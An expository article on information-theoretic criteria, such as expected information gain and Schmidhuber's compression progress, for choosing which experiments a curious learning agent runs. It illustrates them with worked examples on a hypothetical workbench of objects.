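# Compression-based criteria for choosing which experiments an agent should run

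## What it means for an agent to choose an experiment

Choosing an experiment means deciding what to do in order to learn. The problem arises in statistics, where a researcher must choose a design before collecting data, and in machine learning, where an agent (a program or robot that acts on its surroundings and observes the results) must decide what to try next. An experiment is a sequence of actions and the observations that follow. The agent uses those observations to update its world model, which it uses to predict observations from actions, and then chooses another experiment. For example, a robot might push a block, watch it slide, revise its estimate of how slippery the floor is, and then decide to push harder.

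Most work on such agents belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Usually a person supplies the reward, such as points in a game. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, call this extrinsic reward and contrast it with intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself without an outside task. Intrinsic reward is useful partly because extrinsic reward can be rare. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent gets no reward until it finds an object or reaches an exit, and simple random exploration almost never gets that far. An intrinsic reward gives the agent something to pursue in the meantime, or when there is no task at all.

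One family of intrinsic rewards measures information in bits. The oldest of these comes from statistics. In 1956 Lindley proposed valuing an experiment by how much it is expected to change beliefs, for cases where the aim is "to gain knowledge about the world" and no decision depends on the result. Work on machine curiosity dates from about 1990. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) described that work in terms of compression, with the agent rewarded whenever it finds a shorter description of its past observations. Causal versions followed around 2020. *Causal Curiosity* (Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2020) rewarded agents for experiments whose outcomes have short descriptions, and the agents learned to lift blocks to sort them by weight.

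### Measuring information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty about something that can turn out in several ways. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Entropy also limits how short messages can be on average. If a source emits the letter A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each, its entropy is 1.75 bits. The code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 use 1.75 bits per letter on average, and no decodable code uses fewer. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) presents Claude Shannon's general theorem that the best average code length lies between the entropy and the entropy plus one bit. The ideal code length for an outcome of probability p is log₂(1/p)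 bits, so more probable outcomes get shorter code words.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one thing on learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that X still has, on average, once Y is known. Let rain tomorrow be as likely as not, and let a forecast be right three times in four whatever the weather. Uncertainty about rain stands at 1 bit before the forecast and 0.81 bits after it, so the mutual information is 0.19 bits. A forecaster who tosses a coin provides 0 bits.

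The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which goes back to Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)/q(x).

The divergence of p from q is the average number of extra bits used by a code built for q when the outcomes follow p. In the weather case, a forecast of rain moves the probabilities of rain and no rain from (1/2, 1/2) to (3/4, 1/4), and the divergence of the new belief from the old is 0.19 bits. This matches the mutual information found earlier, which always equals the divergence averaged over all possible forecasts. The order of the arguments matters, since taking the old belief as p and the new one as q gives 0.21 bits.

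All of these quantities depend on probabilities, so they say nothing about a single message on its own. A source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, as Grünwald and Vitányi point out, even if each of the two is enormously complicated. Kolmogorov complexity deals with the individual string. It is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives three strings of 10,000 bits as illustrations:

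- 2,500 copies of 0001, which a one-line loop prints.
- 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, for which the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the string, since it can do little more than quote it.
- A string with about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern. Each symbol carries about 0.72 bits, so roughly 7,200 bits suffice.

Kolmogorov complexity has two practical drawbacks. It is uncomputable, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary string and return the shortest program for it. It also depends on the description language, which is the programming language those programs are written in. The invariance theorem limits this dependence, because the shortest programs for a string in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. But the constant can be as large as the length of a translator from one language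 to the other. If the translator takes 5,000 bits, the theorem gives a tight bound for a string whose shortest program is a million bits long, but is almost useless for a 100-bit string.

The minimum description length principle (MDL) is the usual workable substitute, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe it as a practical approximation of Kolmogorov complexity. It swaps the general-purpose language for a narrower one in which somebody can actually compute the lengths. In its simplest form, the two-part code, one picks the hypothesis H that minimises

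L(H) + L(D|H),

the bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the bits needed to state the data D with the hypothesis in hand. For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities, the second term is log₂ 1/P(D|H).

Suppose a record of 1,000 coin tosses contains 800 heads. Suppose also that it takes 1 bit to specify a fair coin and 11 bits to specify a biased one, including 10 for the size of the bias. Encoding the hypothesis and the record together takes 1 + 1,000 = 1,001 bits with the fair coin and 11 + 722 = 733 bits with a bias of 0.8, so MDL selects the biased coin. With only 10 tosses and 8 heads, the totals are 11 bits for the fair coin and about 18 for the biased coin. MDL then selects the fair coin, because eight heads in ten tosses is too little evidence to justify the more complicated hypothesis.

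Which hypothesis is preferred depends on the code used to describe the hypotheses. Suppose the code allows only four biases, including 0.8, so that specifying one takes 3 bits in all. The biased coin then needs about 10.2 bits for the ten tosses, which is less than the fair coin needs for the same data. Grünwald treats this as a real problem for the two-part code, since the same hypothesis can have a long description under one code and a short one under another. The problem shrinks as data accumulate, so it matters most when an agent has just started exploring and has few data.

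### Scoring data and choosing data

In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) complain that researchers in both statistics and machine learning have given much less attention to quantitative methods for acquiring data than to methods for using it. Schmidhuber makes a similar complaint about unsupervised learning, the search for regularities in unlabelled data. He writes that it "just analyzes and encodes the data but does not choose it", whereas a scientist chooses experiments and a baby chooses its toys.

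An agent can't choose good experiments just by collecting whatever data score best, even if the score works well on data it already has. MDL's two-part code, for example, ranks hypotheses about one fixed record, and a shorter total means a better hypothesis. But if the agent can also choose the record, it can get the shortest total by choosing one that contains almost no information. A million identical black frames from a camera in a dark room can be described in a few dozen bits. Schmidhuber uses this example of an agent that always stays in the dark and has an "extremely compressible and uninteresting" history. If the agent instead seeks records that are hard to compress, it will choose a screen full of white noise, where, as in the dark room, there is nothing to learn.

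A second difference is that a score for data needs a finished record, but the agent must choose an experiment before the record exists. Rainforth and colleagues therefore split an experiment into a design, which the experimenter controls, and an outcome, which is a random variable until the experiment has run. The value of a design is an average over its possible outcomes. If a test has a one in ten chance of coming out positive, and a positive result is worth 5 bits and a negative one nothing, the test is worth half a bit in advance. The probabilities in that average come from the agent's current world model, which the experiment is meant to improve. If that model is badly wrong, the agent can be badly wrong about which experiments are worth running, and Rainforth and colleagues concede that their own approach depends on how well the model matches reality.

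An agent can fix a whole series of experimental designs at the start, or it can choose one, run it, update its beliefs and then choose the next. The second way usually does better because each choice can use the earlier results.

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem as follows. Each episode has a hidden parameter θ, drawn at random and then fixed, that governs how the environment responds to actions. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing its next action based on everything it has done and observed so far. It has no task, and its reward depends only on its actions and observations. Ideally, the reward is highest when these are most informative about θ.

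### Hidden causes

In many environments θ has parts that a person would want to know separately. Sontakke and colleagues give the example of a block that does not move when an agent pushes it. The block may be heavy or the floor may be rough, and the failed push does not show which.

A block on a level floor, for example, starts to slide when the push exceeds its mass times its friction coefficient times the strength of gravity, which is about 10 in metric units. A 2 kg block with a coefficient of 0.5 and a 1 kg block with a coefficient of 1 both need a push of 10 newtons. An agent that only pushes, and records only whether the block moved, cannot tell the two apart however often it repeats the experiment. An upward pull of 15 newtons distinguishes them because it lifts the lighter block but not the heavier one, and friction does not affect the lift. Once the agent knows the mass, it can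 calculate the friction coefficient from the pushes.

Mass and friction are causal factors: properties of the environment whose values change the outcome of some experiment. To make this exact one needs the idea of an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and leaves the rest of the system's workings alone. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, explain the contrast with umbrellas. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it. Writing do(h = v) for an intervention that sets factor h to the value v, Sontakke and colleagues require that some sequence of actions a give observations o with

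p(o | do(h = v), a) ≠ p(o | do(h = v′), a)

whenever v and v′ differ. They also require the outcomes to fall into clearly separate groups, such as "lifted" and "not lifted". Their agent cannot reach in and reset a block's mass. It applies the same actions to many blocks and compares the results.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot replace the idea of an intervention. Schölkopf and colleagues imagine a web shop that recommends a laptop to a customer looking for a laptop rucksack. Knowing whether a customer bought a laptop reduces uncertainty about whether they bought a rucksack by exactly as much as the reverse, so mutual information cannot show that buying a laptop leads people to buy a rucksack and seldom the other way round.

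The example so far has assumed that the agent already has the variables "mass" and "friction". A robot with a camera receives only pixels, which don't directly record an object's mass. Causal representation learning is the attempt to learn causal variables from such raw observations. Schölkopf and colleagues note that the variables a learner can recover depend partly on the interventions available to it. An agent that only pushes the block has data to support just one variable, the product of mass and friction. It must also lift the block before its data support treating them as two variables. The choice of experiments therefore affects which variables an agent learns, as well as how accurately it knows their values.

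### The bench

Four objects on a workbench are enough to show where the scores differ. The agent starts out knowing everything in the second column below, its instruments make no errors, and each experiment takes one step.

| Object | What the agent knows | What one experiment shows | What a repeat shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | It is medicine or poison, with probability one half each | A test settles which | The same answer |
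| Plate | It carries a fixed string of 100 random bits | A reading gives the whole string | The same string |
| Screen | It displays 100 fresh random bits at every look | 100 bits | 100 new bits, unrelated to the last |
| Panel | Each of its eight lamps has its own switch, and the agent knows the wiring | The lamps light as the switches dictate | Any of 256 patterns, each one predictable |

Before the first experiment, the entropy of the outcome is 1 bit for the pill, 100 bits each for the plate and the screen, and zero for the panel once the agent has decided how to set the switches. The plate and the screen differ in entropy only at the second look, when the plate has become perfectly predictable and the screen is as unpredictable as before.

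A person at this bench would test the pill first, because somebody may be about to swallow it, while the number on the plate may matter to nobody. Real agents don't have time to run every experiment, so how they rank experiments determines what they find out. Does a score based only on information lead an agent to the variables people care about?

Information theory itself gives reason for doubt. Shannon set the meaning of messages aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", so a bit of information about poison counts as much as a bit of a serial number. The block example is somewhat more encouraging, since people do care about mass and friction, presumably in part because these variables help to predict so much else.

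The same worry arises in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026), which analyses a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. The machine also has a display that responds to button presses with digits and random colours, by a rule the agent already knows. At startup the agent can inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off permanently. The paper proves that an agent rewarded for surprising observations always does best to skip the inspection, because the display keeps producing surprises indefinitely while the inspection gives its answer only once.

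## Information gain: the expected change in belief

Lindley's measure scores an experiment by the uncertainty that the agent expects it to remove. Write θ for the target, the unknown that the agent wants to learn about, and p(θ) for its prior, meaning its beliefs before the experiment. Experiment d then produces an outcome x, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, p(θ|x,d). The expected information gain is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posterior:

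EIG(d) = H(θ) − Σ p(x|d) H(θ|x,d).

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, so it equals the conditional entropy H(θ|X), and the whole expression is the mutual information I(θ;X) between target and outcome. Because mutual information is symmetric, the same number also comes out as

EIG(d) = H(X|d) − H(X|θ,d).

Here H(X|d) is the agent's uncertainty about the outcome, and H(X|θ,d) is the uncertainty that noise would still leave if the agent knew θ. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes the two forms as an inferential and a predictive view of the same quantity. The predictive form is often easier to calculate.

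To score the bench, let θ be everything fixed about it that the agent does not know, namely what the pill is and what is written on the plate. All figures are in bits.

| Object | Uncertainty about the outcome | Noise | Information gain | Gain from a second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Screen | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Panel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

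Knowing θ would not help predict the screen, so the screen's score is zero once the noise is subtracted. An agent using this score therefore avoids both the screen and the panel. The plate scores as much as a hundred pills.

A test can have a positive expected information gain even if one of its possible results would make the agent less certain. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the pill is medicine, and the test is wrong 10% of the time. The agent's prior entropy is 0.47 bits. If the test indicates poison, the agent should consider medicine and poison equally likely, which raises the entropy to 1 bit. A medicine result lowers it to 0.10 bits. The test indicates poison 18% of the time, so the average gain over both results is 0.21 bits.

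One can also score a single outcome by the divergence of the posterior from the prior, which is never negative. This gives 0.74 bits for the poison result and 0.10 for the other, and the average is again 0.21. The choice of measure makes no difference to an agent that compares experiments in advance, but an agent rewarded afterwards would get −0.53 bits for the poison result under the drop in entropy and +0.74 under the divergence. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, reward an agent with the drop in entropy, while Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use the divergence.

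The scores above depend on the prior, but Lindley used the measure to rank certain pairs of experiments without reference to any prior. For example, an exact test of the pill is at least as informative as the unreliable one, whatever the agent believes beforehand.

### Seeking information and seeking noise

Statisticians usually apply the measure to a few parameters of a specified model. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) applied it to the whole environment in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*. Their agent has a countable list of possible environments, each a rule that gives the probabilities of observations from the actions so far. In the case that interests them most, the list contains every environment that a program can simulate, and the prior favours those with short programs.

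Let w(ν|h) be the weight that the agent gives to environment ν after history h. The agent predicts with the weighted average of all the environments, called the mixture ξ. Write ν^π and ξ^π for the probabilities that ν and ξ assign to the next m observations if the agent follows policy π. The information-seeking value of the policy is

V_IG(π) = Σ w(ν|h) D(ν^π‖ξ^π),

summed over environments. This is the expected information gain about which environment is the true one. An older design, the entropy-seeking agent, maximises the entropy of the predicted observations instead:

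V_Ent(π) = H(ξ^π) = V_IG(π) + Σ w(ν|h) H(ν^π).

The extra term is the noise that the agent expects. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that when every environment on the list is deterministic, this term is zero and the two values are equal. Otherwise, the entropy-seeking agent gets reward from noise. Orseau, who introduced that agent in 2011, conceded in MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that it "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

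With three steps at the bench, an entropy-seeker can collect 300 bits by watching the screen three times. It will never test the pill, because a test would yield 99 fewer bits than watching the screen. An information-seeker reads the plate and tests the pill, in either order, for a total of 101 bits, and has no preference about how to use the third step.

Like noise, the chance that an environment stops without producing an observation can mislead an entropy-seeking agent. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs two equally likely environments that can stop in this way. Action α produces a 0 in one environment and a 1 in the other, but only with probability 0.1. Action β produces a 0 in both, with probability 0.5. Only α can reveal which environment the agent is in. If the agent counts entropy over the observations alone and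 ignores the chance of stopping, α scores 0.43 bits and β scores 0.5, so it chooses β and learns nothing. Rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to one fixes this.

Orseau and colleagues proved that the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Cohen and colleagues use a version of the argument for a related agent, and it is short enough to follow here. Let μ be the true environment. V_IG is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of those terms belongs to μ, so for every policy π

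V_IG(π) ≥ w(μ|h) D(μ^π‖ξ^π).

If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can learn only a finite amount, so the highest V_IG that any policy offers falls to zero as it learns. With probability 1, w(μ|h) also stays above some positive number. The divergence must therefore shrink to zero for every policy, including those the agent has never followed. A Bayesian agent that pursues reward has no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter note that it learns the value of its own policy but generally not the results of actions it doesn't try.

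The proof assumes that the true environment is on the list with a positive prior weight, that the prior has finite entropy, and that there is a limit on how far ahead the agent cares. It doesn't give a convergence rate, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes concrete rates as probably impossible for classes of environments this large.

Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, because a trap usually reduces how much it can learn. Suppose the agent could identify the pill by swallowing it, but poison would shut the agent down right after the result. Swallowing the pill and then reading the plate has an expected gain of 1 + ½ × 100 = 51 bits, compared with 101 bits for testing the pill first. But reading the plate and then swallowing the pill also has an expected gain of 101 bits, so once there is nothing else to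 learn, the agent has no reason to prefer testing the pill to swallowing it.

In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) studied agents that explore in order to earn reward. They proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent that is certain to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The agent still meets the optimality guarantee, because the guarantee compares it only with the best that is still possible after what has already happened to it.

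### Several experiments in a row

Information gain adds up over a sequence of experiments by the chain rule:

I(θ; X₁, X₂) = I(θ; X₁) + I(θ; X₂|X₁).

The last term is the average gain from the second experiment, given what the first has shown. Reading the plate twice yields 100 + 0 bits, so the agent can't inflate its score by repetition. The same rule extends to any number of experiments, and the total cannot exceed H(θ), which is 101 bits for the bench.

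A greedy agent takes whichever experiment has the highest gain at the next step. This can fail when one action only prepares for another. If the plate is in a closed drawer that takes one step to open, an agent with two steps can get 100 bits by opening the drawer and reading the plate. The greedy agent tests the pill instead, because that gains 1 bit and opening the drawer gains 0. After that, every available action scores zero, so it has no reason to open the drawer, however many steps it has left.

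Cohen and colleagues address this by having their agent consider "expeditions", plans of m exploratory steps that it scores by their total expected gain. The agent mostly pursues reward, but at each step it may follow an expedition instead, with a probability that is proportional to the expected gain and capped at 1/(m²(m+1)). For a ten-step expedition the cap is 1 in 1,100, and because the agent decides again at every step, the chance of choosing that expedition ten times in a row is at most about 1 in 10³⁰. The agent may take the same actions for other reasons, and these odds are enough for the theorem, which allows infinite time, but they are too low for a robot.

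Planning ahead exactly also requires a lot of computation, because to choose an action the agent must work out the best next action for each observation that could follow, and so on for every later step. Aslanides and colleagues write this as a nested series of maximisations over actions and sums over observations. Their test environments are small grids with five actions and 16 possible observations, which makes 80 branches per step and about 10¹⁹ branches when looking ten steps ahead. For the universal list of environments, Leike and Hutter show that a program can approximate a nearly optimal knowledge-seeking policy ever more closely, but however long it runs, nobody running it can tell when its current answer is close enough.

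### Approximations for neural networks

A neural network with a million weights has no practical list of hypotheses to update, so researchers have looked for cheaper stand-ins for the posterior. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, approximated it with a variational posterior, a simple distribution that they adjust until it fits as well as it can. The method works as follows:

1. A network predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and action. Each weight has a Gaussian distribution instead of a single value, with a mean and a spread σ, and the method treats the weights as independent.
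2. After new observations, the agent adjusts the Gaussians to predict the data better, with a penalty for moving far from the old ones.
3. The agent adds to its task reward a bonus proportional to the divergence of the new Gaussians from the old.

If the mean of one weight moves by δ while its spread σ stays the same, the divergence is δ²/(2σ²), multiplied by 1.44 to convert it to bits. A shift of 0.1 gives a bonus of 0.72 bits when the spread was 0.1, but only 0.007 bits when it was 1. The agent therefore gets the largest bonus for changing a belief it was sure of. In simulated control tasks where reward was very rare, agents with this bonus did much better than agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions.

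VIME measures information gain about the model's weights, which is a weakness because different weights can make the same predictions. An agent can therefore gain information about its weights without learning anything about the world. The agent also computes the bonus only after it has acted, so it has to learn from experience which actions tend to produce it.

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, addressed the second problem with a system called Plan2Explore. It first learns a world model that condenses camera images into a compact internal state. Several small networks, each with different starting weights, then learn to predict the features of the next image. Their predictions agree where data are plentiful but usually differ where data are scarce, and the variance of these predictions is the intrinsic reward. The agent can compute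 this variance for imagined futures, so it trains its exploration policy inside the world model and can plan towards places it has not yet visited.

The predictive form links the networks' disagreement to information gain. If outcomes are Gaussian with noise variance s², and the networks' predictions have variance V, the gain is roughly ½ log₂(1 + V/s²). Three networks that predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have V = 0.06, so the gain is 1 bit if s² is 0.02 and half a bit if s² is 0.06. Plan2Explore assumes that the noise is the same everywhere, in which case ranking experiments by V also ranks them by gain. At the noisy screen, well-trained networks should all predict the same average grey, and their disagreement should fade. On 20 simulated control tasks, the system explored without any task reward and then nearly matched an agent that received the reward throughout.

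Others have since built on both methods, and the ensemble idea is still in use. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2025) estimates information gain from an ensemble's disagreement and combines it with the task reward. Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) investigate basing curiosity on in-context learning, in which a network adapts to the data in its input without changing its weights.

In Bayesian experimental design, which grew out of Lindley's proposal, researchers usually estimate the expected gain by simulation. They draw many possible values of θ and many outcomes, then average the gain over them. Estimating how probable each simulated outcome was requires an inner average, which makes the overall estimate noisy and biased. An optimiser therefore tends to pick designs whose scores happen to be too high. On a ten-dimensional regression problem with 16 outer and 16 inner samples,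 Abdulsamad and colleagues found that ordinary optimisation fell short of the best achievable score by 0.33 on average. A method that spreads its choice over many designs, with a penalty when that spread is far from uniform, fell short by 0.08. Researchers also train design policies in advance on simulated experiments to avoid repeating such calculations during an experiment.

### When the agent's assumptions are wrong

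Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that the pill is medicine. An exact test then has an expected information gain of only 0.011 bits, less than almost any other informative experiment. The test would move the agent's beliefs by 10 bits if the pill were poison, but the agent gives that a probability of only 0.1%. The theorem about knowledge-seeking agents holds for any prior that gives the truth positive weight, so a bad prior of this kind only delays them, though perhaps for longer than anyone can wait. They never recover from a prior that gives the truth zero weight.

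A wrong model does more damage because the agent uses it both to choose experiments and to learn from the results. Suppose the truth is the curve y = x² for x between −1 and 1, and the agent fits a straight line to noisy measurements. For a straight line, the most informative measurements are always at the ends, where they give the most precise estimate of the slope. At both ends y averages 1, so the agent settles on the flat line y = 1, with a mean squared error of 0.53 over the whole range. Evenly spaced measurements would have led it to y = 1/3, with an error of 0.09. More measurements at the ends only make the agent more confident that y = 1.

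Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split such errors into parts. One part is the distance from the truth to the best model the agent could have learned, here 0.09. Another is the distance from that best model to the one the agent learned, here 0.44. A third term is positive when these two errors reinforce each other and negative when they partly cancel. It is zero for the straight line but need not be in general. Expected information gain has no term that favors data representative of the cases the agent will later face, or data that make the errors cancel. Tang and colleagues add both terms in a new criterion, R-IDeA, and report that it outperforms information gain alone.

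The result has not held up everywhere. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, which shares two authors with that work, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) found that R-IDeA did far worse than the alternatives in a simulated drug study with a wrong model. Their own remedy changes how the agent learns by replacing the probability of the data in Bayes' rule with a loss function that can give less weight to suspicious readings. It uses the same loss to score experiments.

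One test was to locate two hidden objects from 30 measurements of signal strength. With a correct model, standard design concentrated its measurements around the objects, and it still worked well when the noise model was only slightly wrong. When some readings were corrupt, it explored badly and failed to find both objects, while the robust method succeeded. In the drug study, the robust method learned more slowly than standard design when the model was right, but it often did best when the model was wrong, including when half the readings were liable to be outliers.

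Abdulsamad and colleagues object that this remedy is ad hoc, and derive their own from a game in which the experimenter chooses a design and an opponent then picks the least helpful world within a fixed divergence of the experimenter's model. The solution is to raise the probability of the data to a power α between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. With α = ½, a pill test that is right nine times in ten moves an even prior to 75% instead of 90%. For α near 1, an experiment's score is roughly its usual information gain minus a penalty for how much the gain varies.

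Abdulsamad and colleagues compared their method with Barlas and colleagues' on a simulated trial that divides 100 people between treatments A and B, with results more variable than the model assumed. Standard design had an average error of 0.106. With α at 0.147, Abdulsamad and colleagues' method had an error of 0.071 and Barlas and colleagues' had 0.076. With α at 0.011, both did worse than standard design, with errors of 0.120 and 0.132 respectively. The advantage therefore depends on choosing α well, which Abdulsamad and colleagues leave to the experimenter's judgement. At both values of α, their method also assigned nobody to treatment A. That may reduce the average error, but it is an odd way to compare two treatments, because the experimenter's conclusions about A then come entirely from the prior.

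An older proposal uses one model to learn from the data and a richer one to predict what data an experiment will produce. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review, calls such approaches "at best a partial solution" because they work only if someone can write the richer model. The robust methods don't need a richer model, but they leave the agent with the variables it started with. An agent that fits straight lines will become less confident under these methods but still cannot represent a curve. Abdulsamad and colleagues point to work that comes closer to solving this problem by adding a flexible component to the model.

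A correct model and a sensible prior don't determine what the target should be. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, distinguish information about a parameter from information about a future observation, and the two can rank experiments differently. In the bench example, if the target is only whether the pill is poison, the test still scores 1 bit but reading the plate scores zero. A person has to choose the target, and that choice reintroduces part of the task that intrinsic reward was supposed to make unnecessary. Orseau and colleagues' agent takes the whole environment as its target, so it reads the plate if it has time for only one experiment.

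## Compression progress: the gain in describing past data

An agent that maximises information gain needs a target and a prior. Schmidhuber's alternative has no explicit target. The agent keeps a record of everything it has done and observed, along with a compressor, a program that describes the record in fewer bits. It earns reward whenever the compressor improves. Let h be the record so far and C(p, h) the number of bits it takes to describe h with compressor p. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, sets the reward, in its simplest form, to

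r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

To measure compression progress, the old and new compressors must describe the same record. Suppose the old compressor needs 700 bits for yesterday's record and 780 for today's longer one, and the new compressor needs 720 for today's. The new compressor saves 60 bits on today's record, but comparing its 720 bits with yesterday's 700 would make the agent look worse.

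The count includes the compressor itself, as in MDL. Otherwise the agent could earn reward for a compressor that contains the whole record. For a neural network, *On Learning to Think* (Schmidhuber, 2015) suggests a rough method that counts a few bits for each non-zero weight and, for each prediction error, a number of bits that grows with the error's size. If a weight takes 8 bits, 50 extra weights take 400 bits, so they are worth adding only if they reduce the bits needed for the errors by more than 400.

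Schmidhuber's example of a discovery is a video of 100 falling apples, which takes far fewer bits to describe once the agent has found the law of gravity. Suppose the agent records 20 heights for each fall at 10 bits each, or 200 bits per apple. Stating the law takes 500 bits, and each fall then needs 40 bits for its starting point and the measurement errors. For 100 apples, the total drops from 20,000 bits to 4,500, so the agent's reward is 15,500 bits. For three apples, the raw record takes 600 bits and using the law takes 620, so the law doesn't shorten the description until the fourth apple.

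### Why the agent earns reward for improvement

An agent rewarded for short descriptions would stay in the dark room. Schmidhuber calls the compressibility of data its "beauty" and the rate at which compressibility improves its "interestingness", and he rewards the agent for interestingness. In the dark room, the agent gets a small reward when its compressor learns that every frame is black, and none after that. It gets no reward from white noise either, because no compressor can shorten the record.

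He arrived at this in two steps. In 1990 he rewarded his first curious agents for prediction errors, which can attract an agent to whatever it can never predict. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvements in prediction.

Past compression progress can lead an agent to new places as well as back to ones it already knows. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives the example of an environment with red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains white noise. After opening a few of each, the agent can learn to open the next unopened red box, because the color of a box predicts whether its contents are learnable.

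### Compression progress at the bench

Suppose the agent's compressor starts by writing out every result in full, and the agent runs each experiment three times before the compressor looks for a shorter description. The scores below ignore the few bits needed to encode "the same again".

| Object | Three results in full | After compression | Compression progress | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
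| Pill | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Plate | 300 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Screen | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Panel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under both criteria, the agent avoids the screen and the panel and ranks the plate far above the pill. The criteria differ in when the agent earns its reward. The agent gets all 100 bits of information gain when it first reads the plate. That reading yields no compression progress, because storing the string in the compressor takes as many bits as writing it down, so the agent saves bits only when the string repeats.

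The few bits ignored in the table matter for the pill. If "the same again" takes 10 bits, the plate still yields 190 bits of progress, but three tests of the pill yield none. The agent would have to test the pill 12 times before that phrase saved any bits. If the compressor had already been able to refer back to earlier results, neither object would have yielded any progress, because the compressor's descriptions would not have improved.

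The total also depends on when the compressor runs. If it runs after every reading of the plate, the second reading yields 100 bits and the third yields nothing, for a total of 100 instead of 200. In general, if the agent starts with an empty record and a compressor of negligible size, the rewards add up to

(bits that each observation cost when the agent first recorded it) − (bits for the whole record at the end).

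Compression progress is the length of the agent's past data before compression minus its length after. Noise adds the same amount to both lengths and cancels. A repeated string adds to the first length every time the agent records it in full, but only once to the second. An agent that read a 100-bit plate ten times before compressing the readings would therefore score 900 bits, so it would have an incentive to delay its compressor if it could. Information gain doesn't create this incentive, because repetition can't inflate it.

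### The reversed divergence

Houthooft and colleagues show in their VIME paper that, for an agent with Bayesian beliefs, compression progress and information gain are closely related. Let q be the agent's belief about the hypotheses θ. The cost of describing data D with the help of q is

(average of log₂ 1/P(D|θ) over q) + D(q‖prior).

The first term is the cost of the data under hypotheses drawn from q, and the second is the cost of stating q itself. The sum always equals

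log₂ 1/P(D) + D(q‖posterior),

so it is smallest when q is the exact posterior. Now subtract the cost under the new belief from the cost under the old one. The term log₂ 1/P(D) cancels. If the agent updates its beliefs exactly, the divergence of the new belief from the posterior is zero, which leaves

compression progress = D(old‖new).

Information gain is D(new‖old), the same divergence with its arguments reversed.

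If a pill test that is right nine times in ten indicates poison, the agent's belief in poison rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The information gain is 0.53 bits and the compression progress is 0.74 bits. Counting bits confirms the second figure. Encoding the result takes 0.15 bits if the pill is poison and 3.32 bits if it is medicine, which averages 1.74 bits under the old belief. Under the new belief the average is 0.47 bits, and stating the change of belief takes another 0.53, for a total of 1.00 bits, which is 0.74 fewer than before.

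The two measures move further apart as the test gets more accurate. If it is right 999 times in 1,000, the information gain is 0.99 bits and the compression progress is 3.98. With an exact test the information gain is 1 bit but the reversed divergence is infinite, because the old belief gave half its weight to a hypothesis under which the result was impossible. (The figures in the table above are finite because that compressor writes results out in full and doesn't rely on any hypothesis.)

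Choosing by compression progress instead of information gain can change which experiment an agent runs. Suppose one experiment answers a single yes-or-no question with 99.9% reliability, while another answers three independent yes-or-no questions with 90% reliability each, and that both answers to every question are equally likely beforehand. The second experiment has more information gain (1.59 bits against 0.99), but the first has more compression progress (3.98 bits against 2.21) because the reversed divergence favours near-certainty about one question over moderate confidence about several.

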